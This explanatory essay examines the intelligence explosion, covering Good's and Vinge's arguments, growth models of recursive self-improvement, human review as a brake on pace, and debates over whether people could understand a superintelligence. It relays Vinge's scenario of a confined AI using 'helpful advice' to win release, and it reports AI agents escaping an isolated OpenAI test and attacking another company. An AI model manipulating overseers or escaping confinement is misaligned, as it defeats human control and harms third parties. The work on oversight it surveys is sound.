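# Human comprehension and control during an intelligence explosion

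## What an intelligence explosion is, and four ways people could be left behind

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build its successor, with or without people taking part. The time from one system to its successor is called the generation time. In most accounts, this process leads to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

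Writers often use "singularity" for the same prospect, which has caused much confusion. In mathematics the word can mean a point where a curve goes to infinity, and some growth models reach such a point at a specific date. In futurism it means the point at which machine intelligence changes the world so much that earlier expectations fail. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a horizon that blocks prediction, and infinite progress. Hardly anyone finds infinite progress plausible, Sandberg noted, but some people dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they think it claims infinite progress. When a model's curve goes to infinity at some date, this is better read as a sign that the model stops applying before then. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site, people who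 work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) now seldom use the word "singularity".

### Good's argument and its condition

The British statistician Irving John Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion to the literature. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, foresaw people handing all the problems of science over to machines, followed by either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. The widely quoted version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. If people had designed it, it could therefore presumably design something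 better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His definition implies that the first machine could design a better one, but an explosion also requires each successor to be enough of an improvement, and to arrive soon enough, for the gains to build on one another. Good's premises don't establish how hard the next improvement will be, and the difficulty might grow faster than the designers' intelligence.

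Good's conclusion about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition many quotations drop (Sandberg's stops one clause short of it). The machine has to be disposed to help, and people have to be able to follow its instructions and carry them out. Good was fairly hopeful about the second requirement, because he expected an instructor to teach the machine first and the machine to teach the instructor later. But he declined to guess what principles the later machines, designed by other machines, would work on. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later he valued one at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but allowed that "the sign is uncertain".

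### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, thought that Good had recognized the runaway but had not pursued its worst consequences. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does the same, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mostly on hardware's steady improvement.

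He argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals solve problems little faster than natural selection can, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what ifs" in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and to humans the change would look like a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

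Vinge also wrote science fiction, and the image of his that stuck came from that field. He wrote that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations soon led to something they could not know. This is interesting as a report of how forecasting felt to one group of forecasters, but it is weak evidence that nobody could know anything beyond the wall.

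Vinge's arguments about control are more substantial. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results in safety. Vinge replied that a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could surely, over some years of the prisoner's time, devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He also argued that building rules into the machine would fail, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able, and competitors would build the unrestricted kind. Laws against building such machines, he thought, would only ensure that someone else built them first.

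The mind in the locked-house story only needs to be fast, and Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly" superhuman. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would still not arrive at a human insight.

So the essay makes claims about forecasting, understanding, speed and control, and Vinge moved freely between them. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, who wanted the idea examined more critically, invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). One commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later known for the book *Superintelligence*, split the singularity into three ideas, which were verticality (technical progress becomes extremely fast), superintelligence, and unpredictability (beyond a certain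 point nobody can know what will happen). Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether it would count as a singularity if the first two came true but people could still foresee a good deal. He thought this question was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people stopped talking past one another.

Bostrom doubted unpredictability in particular. In a passage that *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) reproduces, he argued that people could predict some things with reasonable confidence. For instance, he expected a superintelligence to spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing agents to behave in some ways as economists would expect. Most importantly, he expected a world remade by superintelligent machines to come to fit the values their creators gave them. That last prediction depends on the creators' ability to instil the values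 they intend, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake. He also made the practical objection that if nobody could foresee anything past the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

In a message to the open discussion that followed, Vinge (1998, *Singularity*) reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few more years of technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. These claims are much milder than his idea of a wall.

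### Four ways to be lost

Bostrom's three terms describe the event. They say less about what people would lose in it, and the common fear of "being lost" or "being left behind" covers at least four different losses:

- People cannot predict what comes next.
- People cannot understand what has come, even when they have an explanation and as much time as they want. What fails here is comprehension.
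- People could understand it, but not soon enough to affect what happens next. They have failed to keep pace.
- People can no longer correct, stop or redirect the AI systems, whatever they foresee or understand. This is loss of control.

Anyone can predict that a strong chess engine will beat a human player, but nobody, including its programmers, can say in advance what moves it will play. Yampolskiy points out that the makers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, could predict only that their systems would try to win. He gives a short proof that a person can't foresee every decision of a smarter system. If they could, they could make the same decisions and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption. The proof rules out only exact foresight of every decision, not predictions of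 the result.

People can often comprehend an engine's moves even when they could not predict them. A strong player who reviews the game afterwards, using the engine to see what would have followed from other moves, can usually work out what a baffling move was for. In a game where each side has three minutes, though, that understanding comes too late to help, so a player who eventually comprehends everything has still failed to keep pace. The engine's owner can close the program at any time, so people keep control even though they can neither predict the moves nor keep pace with them.

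The chess example shows that the four are separate, but AI systems in general may be harder to live with than chess engines. An engine can win only by making legal moves on a board, so an owner who knows it will win knows nearly everything that matters. In the wider world, as Yampolskiy stresses, a system could reach a goal in countless ways, most of them unsafe, and people who know the goal still don't know which way the system will take. Switching an engine off also has a drawback, because an owner who closes the program during a match forfeits the match. This is a small-scale example of Vinge's point about competition.

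Control can also fail even if the other three do not. Someone on a ridge may see an avalanche start, know why it is moving and where it will go, have minutes to think, and still be unable to stop it.

In practice one of these losses often leads to another, and the most important link is from pace to control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described this link before Good's 1965 paper or Vinge's. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but that could be years or generations after the machine had done its work, too late for their criticism to be of any use. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener gave the example of existing machines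 that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of working and training, could beat the people who had programmed them.

He compared the danger to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of their position, so the patient falls over. People with a working off-switch have the same problem if they don't know when to use it until it is too late.

Whether people keep pace therefore depends on how the time they need to understand and decide compares with the generation time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people need six months to examine a new AI system and decide what to do about it, while each system produces its successor in three months. After two years, a single team would have dealt with four of eight systems. Several teams working in parallel could clear the backlog, but each verdict would still concern a system two generations old. People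 fall behind in this example even though they can understand every system.

### Three reassurances

Those who think the fears overblown make three main arguments, and they answer different fears.

One objection is that human minds can understand anything that can be explained. The physicist David Deutsch calls minds with this ability universal explainers and counts humans among them. Hanson argued along similar lines against Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish. In its strongest form, the claim is that humans have already crossed the threshold of general reasoning, so a greater mind would differ from theirs only in speed and memory, and people could make up for those with time, tools and cooperation. If that is right, the fear of incomprehension has no basis, but the fear of not keeping pace remains because people would be short of time. Wiener conceded nearly all of this in 1960 and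 was still worried.

Max More, another of Hanson's thirteen, expected a surge rather than a singularity, because a superintelligence would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their speed. The strongest form of this argument is that a loop of improvement cannot run faster than its slowest necessary part. As long as that part is a person who has to approve the next step, people keep pace and have regular chances to say no, which helps with control. The argument depends on the slow parts remaining necessary, and Vinge thought competition would reward whoever removed them. Once the process can bypass institutions, their slowness looks like a danger, which is why Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* urges people to improve slow-moving institutions before an explosion begins.

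Damien Sullivan, also writing for Hanson's symposium, suggested that a singularity may be largely a matter of perspective. Progress is bewildering to anyone who imagines standing still while it goes past, but the people causing it and following it keep revising their picture of the world. This partly answers the fear of unpredictability. People who update at every step can often foresee the next one, if not the tenth, so Vinge's wall, the point past which they can't predict, keeps moving further into the future. The argument doesn't address control, and gradual adaptation may even make control harder, because if a change never feels like an emergency, there is no obvious day to stop it.

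These arguments do least to address the fear of losing control. Correcting a machine requires understanding, time, the means to do it, and a machine that does not resist. Good's condition that the machine be docile is still relevant to the last of these.

By late 2026 the loop is at least partly running. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May. In July, hundreds of AI agents got out of a supposedly isolated test at its rival OpenAI and attacked another company's systems. Evidence can now partly show how far people are falling behind, and in which of the four ways. It comes from growth models, arguments about the limits of human understanding, experiments in which people learn from or judge more capable AI, recent events in mathematics and at the AI companies, and surveys of what people fear and how the wording of the danger affects them.

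## Growth models: can AI progress outrun the people in the loop?

People will find it harder to keep pace if each round of recursive self-improvement takes less time than the last. Economists already had equations for a similar feedback loop, in which new ideas make an economy richer and a richer economy can pay for more research. Several groups have now applied those equations to AI. Their models include almost nothing about people, and the results depend heavily on one or two numbers that nobody has measured well. But the models show what would have to be true for AI progress to keep accelerating.

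### One equation, three kinds of growth

Most of this work starts from a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI capability on some numerical scale, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r sets how strongly the rate of progress depends on current capability. Suppose A is 1 today and k is 1 per year.

If r = 1, A always rises at a rate equal to its current level, which is exponential growth (A = e^t). It doubles about every eight months for as long as the equation holds. Because the doubling time is constant, no moment on the curve is special, and the writer Kevin Kelly has used this point to argue against the idea of a singularity. If r is less than 1, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

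If r = 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^1.5 and integrating, with A = 1 at the start, gives −2A^(−0.5) = t − 2, so A = (1 − 0.5t)^(−2). As t approaches two years, the bracket approaches zero and A goes to infinity.

| Years from now | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
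| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With these starting values, any r above 1 gives an asymptote at 1/(r − 1) years, which is two years for r = 1.5, ten for r = 1.1 and a hundred for r = 1.01. Growth with r barely above 1 is therefore mathematically explosive, but for decades it would look like ordinary exponential growth.

### Where the exponent comes from

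The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the exponent from a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that theory research produces progress according to

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labor and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If twice as many researchers made twice as much progress, λ would be 1, but they repeat one another's work and have to coordinate, so Jones's theory puts it at 1 or less. With λ = 0.7, doubling the researchers raises progress by only about 60%. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. People tend to make the easy discoveries first, and the larger β is, the more work the next percentage gain takes.

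If a fixed number of people do the research, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially only because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, has grown.

The result changes if AI does all the research. Let A measure efficiency, meaning the number of AI researchers that a given amount of computing power can run. The workforce is then the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

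dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this reduces to the simple equation with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent r exceeds 1 when λ > β, so progress accelerates if the extra labor from a better AI outweighs the extra difficulty of the next idea.

The meaning of r varies between these papers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r for the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort spent on it doubles, which is λ/β in Jones's symbols. This ratio and Ord's exponent are both above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so both show whether progress accelerates, but they differ on how fast. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. Putting 1.4 into Ord's equation by mistake would halve the predicted time to the asymptote. Below, "exponent" refers to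 Ord's quantity and "returns ratio" refers to λ/β.

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The hardware can run only one researcher at first, but two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

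Ideas get harder to find in the model whether or not progress runs away. Progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice the work of the last, so evidence of diminishing returns alone doesn't rule out a runaway, though critics often present it as if it did.

Even a "fizzle", Eth and Davidson's word for progress that slows down, could be fast. With a returns ratio of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They roughly estimate that leading systems were improving at a similar yearly rate in early 2025 from all sources, including better chips and bigger budgets. The fizzle, however, would start with systems that can already do all of AI research.

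Because these equations are built on efficiency, they describe what Ord calls a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. The same hardware runs more and more researchers, all equally capable. Ord treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming smarter. Even without smarter systems, a data center running millions of copies of one good researcher could produce ideas much faster than people could keep up with, though each idea might be within human comprehension.

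### The estimate of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known attempt to put numbers into the equation. Its 20 or so co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Its estimates of the returns ratio come from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth in researchers with the growth in software quality in three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold.

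Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate for training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the pattern continues, the tenth doubling takes about 12 days and the model reaches its asymptote around month 19. Chan and colleagues do not extend the projection that far. They state that the returns ratio must eventually drop below 1 as AI nears computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

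The 17 months start when AI does all AI research, which it does not yet do. The estimate also assumes that the returns ratio stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

The 90% intervals for the three subfields are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies wholly above 1. The λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas Jones's theory caps λ at 1, and Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among the things that slow research down. If λ were capped at 1 and β left at 1.01, progress would fade instead of accelerating. That test is probably too harsh, because when researchers and software both grow steadily, the ratio of λ to β can be estimated much better than either number, so a lower λ would likely come with a lower β. If both were half as large, the ratio would be unchanged, but the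 tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. The timing of the speed-up is therefore much less certain than whether progress accelerates, which is also uncertain.

All the historical data also come from years in which computing power was growing fast. The estimates may attribute to researchers some progress that came from hardware, in which case the true ratio is lower. Eth and Davidson add that researchers may have been picking the easy discoveries at each new scale of computing, which they could not do if the hardware stopped growing. For this reason they cut their best guess from a range of about 1 to 4 down to about 0.5 to 2, which includes the threshold. Other errors make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and the models may undervalue gains in capability, because one brilliant researcher may be worth more than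 any number of mediocre ones.

Experiments need computing power too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor can replace computing power. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that software progress alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. Whether experiments have to grow that way is unknown, but Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.

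Chan and colleagues find a coherent route to an explosion that fits the existing evidence. They judge that AI's productivity gains are not yet large enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though newer systems are probably approaching that point. For this judgment they cite a 2026 paper by two researchers at METR, an organization that tests the most advanced AI systems, and seven other economists. Chan and colleagues' argument is good reason to take an explosion seriously, but it is not a forecast of one.

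### Why generation time decides the shape

In the equations so far, capability feeds back into research continuously and immediately. But an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. Ord adds this delay to the model and gets a quite different result.

Each trip round the loop adds a finite amount to A, so a vertical asymptote requires infinitely many trips in a finite time. Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about taking infinitely many steps in a finite time. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the condition because they add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit. The only other requirement is that A grow without bound, and adding the same small amount on every trip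 is enough for that.

If every round takes a year and each system more than squares the abilities of the last, growth is far faster than exponential, but the curve has no vertical asymptote. If each round instead adds only one point to A but takes half as long as the one before, A goes to infinity in finite time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a case of this kind in 1985. If AI took over the work of doubling the speed of computers, each doubling would halve the time to the next. A first doubling that took two years would be followed by one that took a year, then one that took six months, and so on, with an asymptote after four years.

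Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. New chipmaking technology takes decades, and large training runs can take three months or more. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. Eth and Davidson reply that training runs could also get shorter. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could train a system ten times larger in a third of the time. They expect the need for training to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. The two views are compatible, because an explosion may be very fast without reaching an asymptote.

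The simplest way to set a minimum generation time is to keep a person in the loop. Suppose a company's AI needs 24 weeks to build its first successor, each later successor takes half as long to build as the one before, and people spend two weeks reviewing every new system before it may start work on the next.

| Round | Machine time (weeks) | Human review (weeks) | Whole round (weeks) | Finished in week |
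|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 26 | 26 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 40 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 53 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 56.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 (about 8 hours) | 2 | 2.05 | 68 |

Without the review, infinitely many rounds would fit into 48 weeks. The review makes every round take at least two weeks, so only a finite number can fit into any period. The company still completes four generations in roughly the first year and about 24 in the second, or one every two weeks or so. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, capability would rise 16-fold in the first year and about 17-million-fold in the second.

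These reviewers formally keep pace, because nothing happens until they approve it, but their position worsens in two ways. First, a fault that takes six months of use to appear will, in the later rounds, be found about 13 generations after the system that introduced it, and each of those generations may have inherited it. Second, the review takes up a growing share of each round, rising from 8% of the first to 57% of the fifth and 98% of the tenth, so a manager who wants to go faster will eventually have nothing else to cut. A competitor with the same machines and a one-week review would by then be producing new generations almost twice as fast. The review can hold the pace down only while the company, its competitors or a government keeps it compulsory.

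Ord expects progress to follow roughly this course: it would begin at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI cut the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential once that time could fall no further, and finally level off. He does not present this as reassuring. Even if AI only sped up the existing curve by a constant factor of ten, people would face a decade of progress every year.

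His analysis also implies that people can expect only limited warning. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would never reach an asymptote if the pattern continued, though it looks like the approach to one. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on its whole future course, so short-term measurements can't confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions. Measurements of AI capability are also rough. He suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, which seems sensible because whether people keep pace depends on those times.

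### Do people and institutions set the pace?

The reviewer in the example controls one company's loop. In a broader argument, society as a whole is the reviewer, and progress can't go faster than society allows. Max More relied on this argument in 1998 when he predicted a surge, expecting the effects of superintelligence to be continuous even if it appeared suddenly. His best evidence came from computers. Businesses had used them for decades, he observed, but clear productivity gains had begun to appear only in the few years before he wrote, as companies reorganized their work around the machines. He also doubted that a human-level AI would quickly find a way to build something better, since the world's many human minds could already divide that work among themselves and had not succeeded.

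A stronger version of the argument is that a discovery doesn't count as progress until people adopt it. A drug that no factory makes, or a better method that no engineer has heard of, hasn't helped anyone. On this view, progress can't leave people behind because adoption by people is part of its definition. The argument is right about much technology. Even Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

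Defining progress to include uptake doesn't fully answer the fear of falling behind, because AI systems could still gain abilities and use them before people had taken anything up. Within AI research, the "user" of a discovery is often the next AI system, and Chan and colleagues note that a company can put improved software back to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years. Harmful discoveries can also take effect without public acceptance. Viruses copy themselves and spread, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time, so AI that sped up the design of both would help attackers more. AI can also act on its own findings without anybody's approval, as the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test did.

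People may not adopt AI gradually either. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that a technology usually spreads once adopting it becomes profitable, and that its effect on productivity is then quick and brief. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machinery. If he is right, institutions may shield people from AI for a while, then stop rather abruptly, one industry at a time.

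Other critics focus on the AI research process itself. In September 2026 the technologist and writer Ramez Naam argued in a guest post on Smith's blog that an explosion was not imminent. As Smith summarizes his argument, OpenAI's own data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, continued acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of it costs more than the last, and they infer from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

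Hanson had made a similar point in his 1998 symposium. He wrote that the usual story, in which an engineer makes itself 1% smarter again and again, assumes that the task never gets harder. In practice, he argued, schools teach the most valuable concepts first. Computers had also made engineers much more capable, but chips were not improving any faster because designing them had become harder too.

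These critics are surely right about diminishing returns, but that alone can't settle whether an explosion will happen. The research effort needed per unit of progress would rise on the way to either a fizzle or an explosion, and the outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Until now that workforce has been mostly people, whose numbers don't multiply when software improves. The record of rising effort is therefore evidence about β, but it is little evidence about what happens once the labor is software too.

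Naam's point about money and computing power is harder to answer, because software can't copy those. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer. In its model, advances in one field of research raise productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Together the two effects can offset diminishing returns and make growth explosive. But the second effect depends on sales, investment and construction, the slow human institutions that More had in mind. An explosion that needs the wider economy would give people more time than one that needs only software.

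The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went in a few years from failing at simple sums to beating the best people. In a passage Smith quotes, he argues that both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighboring areas, and that developers in both can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He estimates that AI already works about ten times as fast as people. Since it also doesn't stop at night or on weekends, one automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

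Patel's argument is a good reply to the claim that AI can automate only small pieces of research, since the size of those pieces has been growing fast (by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting research tasks that would take its staff days). It is weaker on speed, because working 50 times faster does not make research 50 times faster if part of the work has to wait for something else. If experiments and training runs take up a tenth of a project's time and don't speed up at all, the project goes about 8.5 times faster. If they take up half, it goes not quite twice as fast. The comparison with mathematics is also loosest here, because a computer can check a proof, but a researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea will work in the largest models. The argument makes a large acceleration believable but doesn't show that it would be close to 50-fold. The size of the acceleration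 depends on the same unanswered question about experiments that affects the growth models.

In 1998, More could assume that AI research was full of steps that needed people's labor, money or permission. Far fewer of those steps remain, and the ones that do, such as approving a training run or paying for a data center, will stay slow only if someone chooses to keep them slow.

### Decisions that do not speed up

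In their Forethought paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if technology sped up but decision-making did not. They imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which actually took 13 days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

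The compression causes trouble only if some things, such as thinking, talking and voting, don't speed up with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version, in which technology changes as much as it really did over the century but people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would then have a tenth of the usual time to understand each development, argue about it and learn from mistakes. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that he believed the government would have taken a quite different and far riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

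The thought experiment illustrates what a large acceleration would do to decisions, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. Its tenfold figure is for technology in general, while the one in Chan and colleagues is for AI software, which could speed up that much without the rest of technology doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue separately that AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, but they expect the speed-up to be uneven. Drug development and particle physics would lag because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. Mathematics and computer science would move fastest because researchers can advance them by reasoning and simulation, and computer science is the field that produces the next AI system. AI advisers might help people decide faster, but a person would still have to read the advice, and legislatures and courts would still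 meet on their old schedules.

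## Arguments about whether human minds could understand a superintelligence

Extra time to read an AI adviser's report is useful only to someone who can understand it, and Vinge suspected that past a certain point no amount of time would be enough. He imagined bringing two visitors to the present in remarks from about 1997, which More reproduced in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death in 2024. Someone could explain to Mark Twain how the modern world worked within a day or two of his arrival by time machine. A goldfish given the same lessons would stay "permanently clueless". All earlier progress had been the kind that Twain could catch up with, but Vinge expected progress after the singularity to leave people in the position of the goldfish.

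Vinge had put it even more strongly in an interview for *Wired*, saying he used the word "singularity" because things would be "completely unknowable" beyond that point (Kelly, 1995, *Singular Visionary*).

The comparison assumes that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above goldfish, and that a gap of that size always prevents understanding. Hanson, in his contribution to the symposium he organized in 1998, accepted that future minds might be far more capable than ours but denied that this would make them incomprehensible.

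### Why the goldfish fails

Hanson argued that understanding depends on whether a mind can handle abstract ideas at all, and rejected a single ladder of intelligence on which every creature baffles those well below it. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish restricted systems, which can express only a few kinds of claim, from general ones, which can express a very wide range and, with enough steps, work out a huge range of results. Animals have impressive particular skills but can do little to abstract from their experience or pass it on. Humans became general when they acquired language. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't understand anything in the abstract, so its failure is poor evidence about creatures that can think abstractly.

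Hanson thought that once a mind can think abstractly, its understanding of other minds depends on how much it knows about minds in general. Even quite stupid programs could take in almost anything that people spelled out in enough detail, and CYC, a long-running attempt to give a computer common sense, needed less detail. Understanding the most capable future minds might take concepts that nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't learn or invent them. He pointed to quantum computing, where researchers had learned a great deal in a few years of serious work.

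He then addressed complexity, arguing that one person can hold only so much in mind, but groups already understand things that no member understands and run systems that no member could run alone. Damien Sullivan returned to this point in the email discussion after the symposium (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he argued that companies were already superintelligences of a kind, with human chief executives whose decisions drew on more work than one mind could do.

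Hanson's point about abstraction greatly weakens the goldfish comparison, but his point about groups is less convincing. When a company understands an airliner, each engineer understands a part and trusts colleagues about the rest. This works because people designed the parts to be separable and can describe how they connect. A superintelligence would not need to design things that way, and every specialist might miss a fault that appears only when thousands of parts interact. The remark about detail is also open to doubt, since a sufficiently detailed explanation might be too long for anyone to read.

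In his reply to the criticism, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against it, only points that supported his intuition, several of which relied on analogies with large computer networks. In a short 1996 essay, he had imagined such a network, in which minds merged and divided as their connections changed, so that the human idea of a lasting self hardly applied to them. He still felt that superhumans would be unknowable, but he defended only his milder claim that progress would become less understandable. He also said that a view like Hanson's had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

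Vinge had begun to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no larger than a person's. People are conscious of only a small fraction of what their brains do, and a superhuman might likewise have a fairly ordinary top level that made the decisions, with an enormous amount of unconscious processing beneath it. It would seem a lot like a human with extraordinarily good "intuition". If Vinge was right, people might understand what such a mind wanted and still be unable to trace how it reached its conclusions. The mind might be unable to tell them, because the work would have happened outside its awareness. That would be a problem for Hanson's argument, which assumes that someone is in a position to explain.

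On 7 September 1998 Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. They still disagreed about timing. Hanson believed most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

### Predicting a mind one does not understand

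An insect can't understand people, but the programmer Hal Finney pointed out in the email discussion that it can still predict something about them. Its instincts amount to a simple model of the world that works about as well for people as for everything else. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape people with nets. Fleas, lice and cockroaches thrive around people. By analogy, people might correctly predict the parts of a superintelligence's behavior that matter to them without understanding its thoughts.

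The comparison with insects offers limited reassurance that humans could understand a superintelligence. Insects got their instincts through millions of years of selection, during which the ones with poor models died, and a cockroach's model fails without warning when someone invents a new poison.

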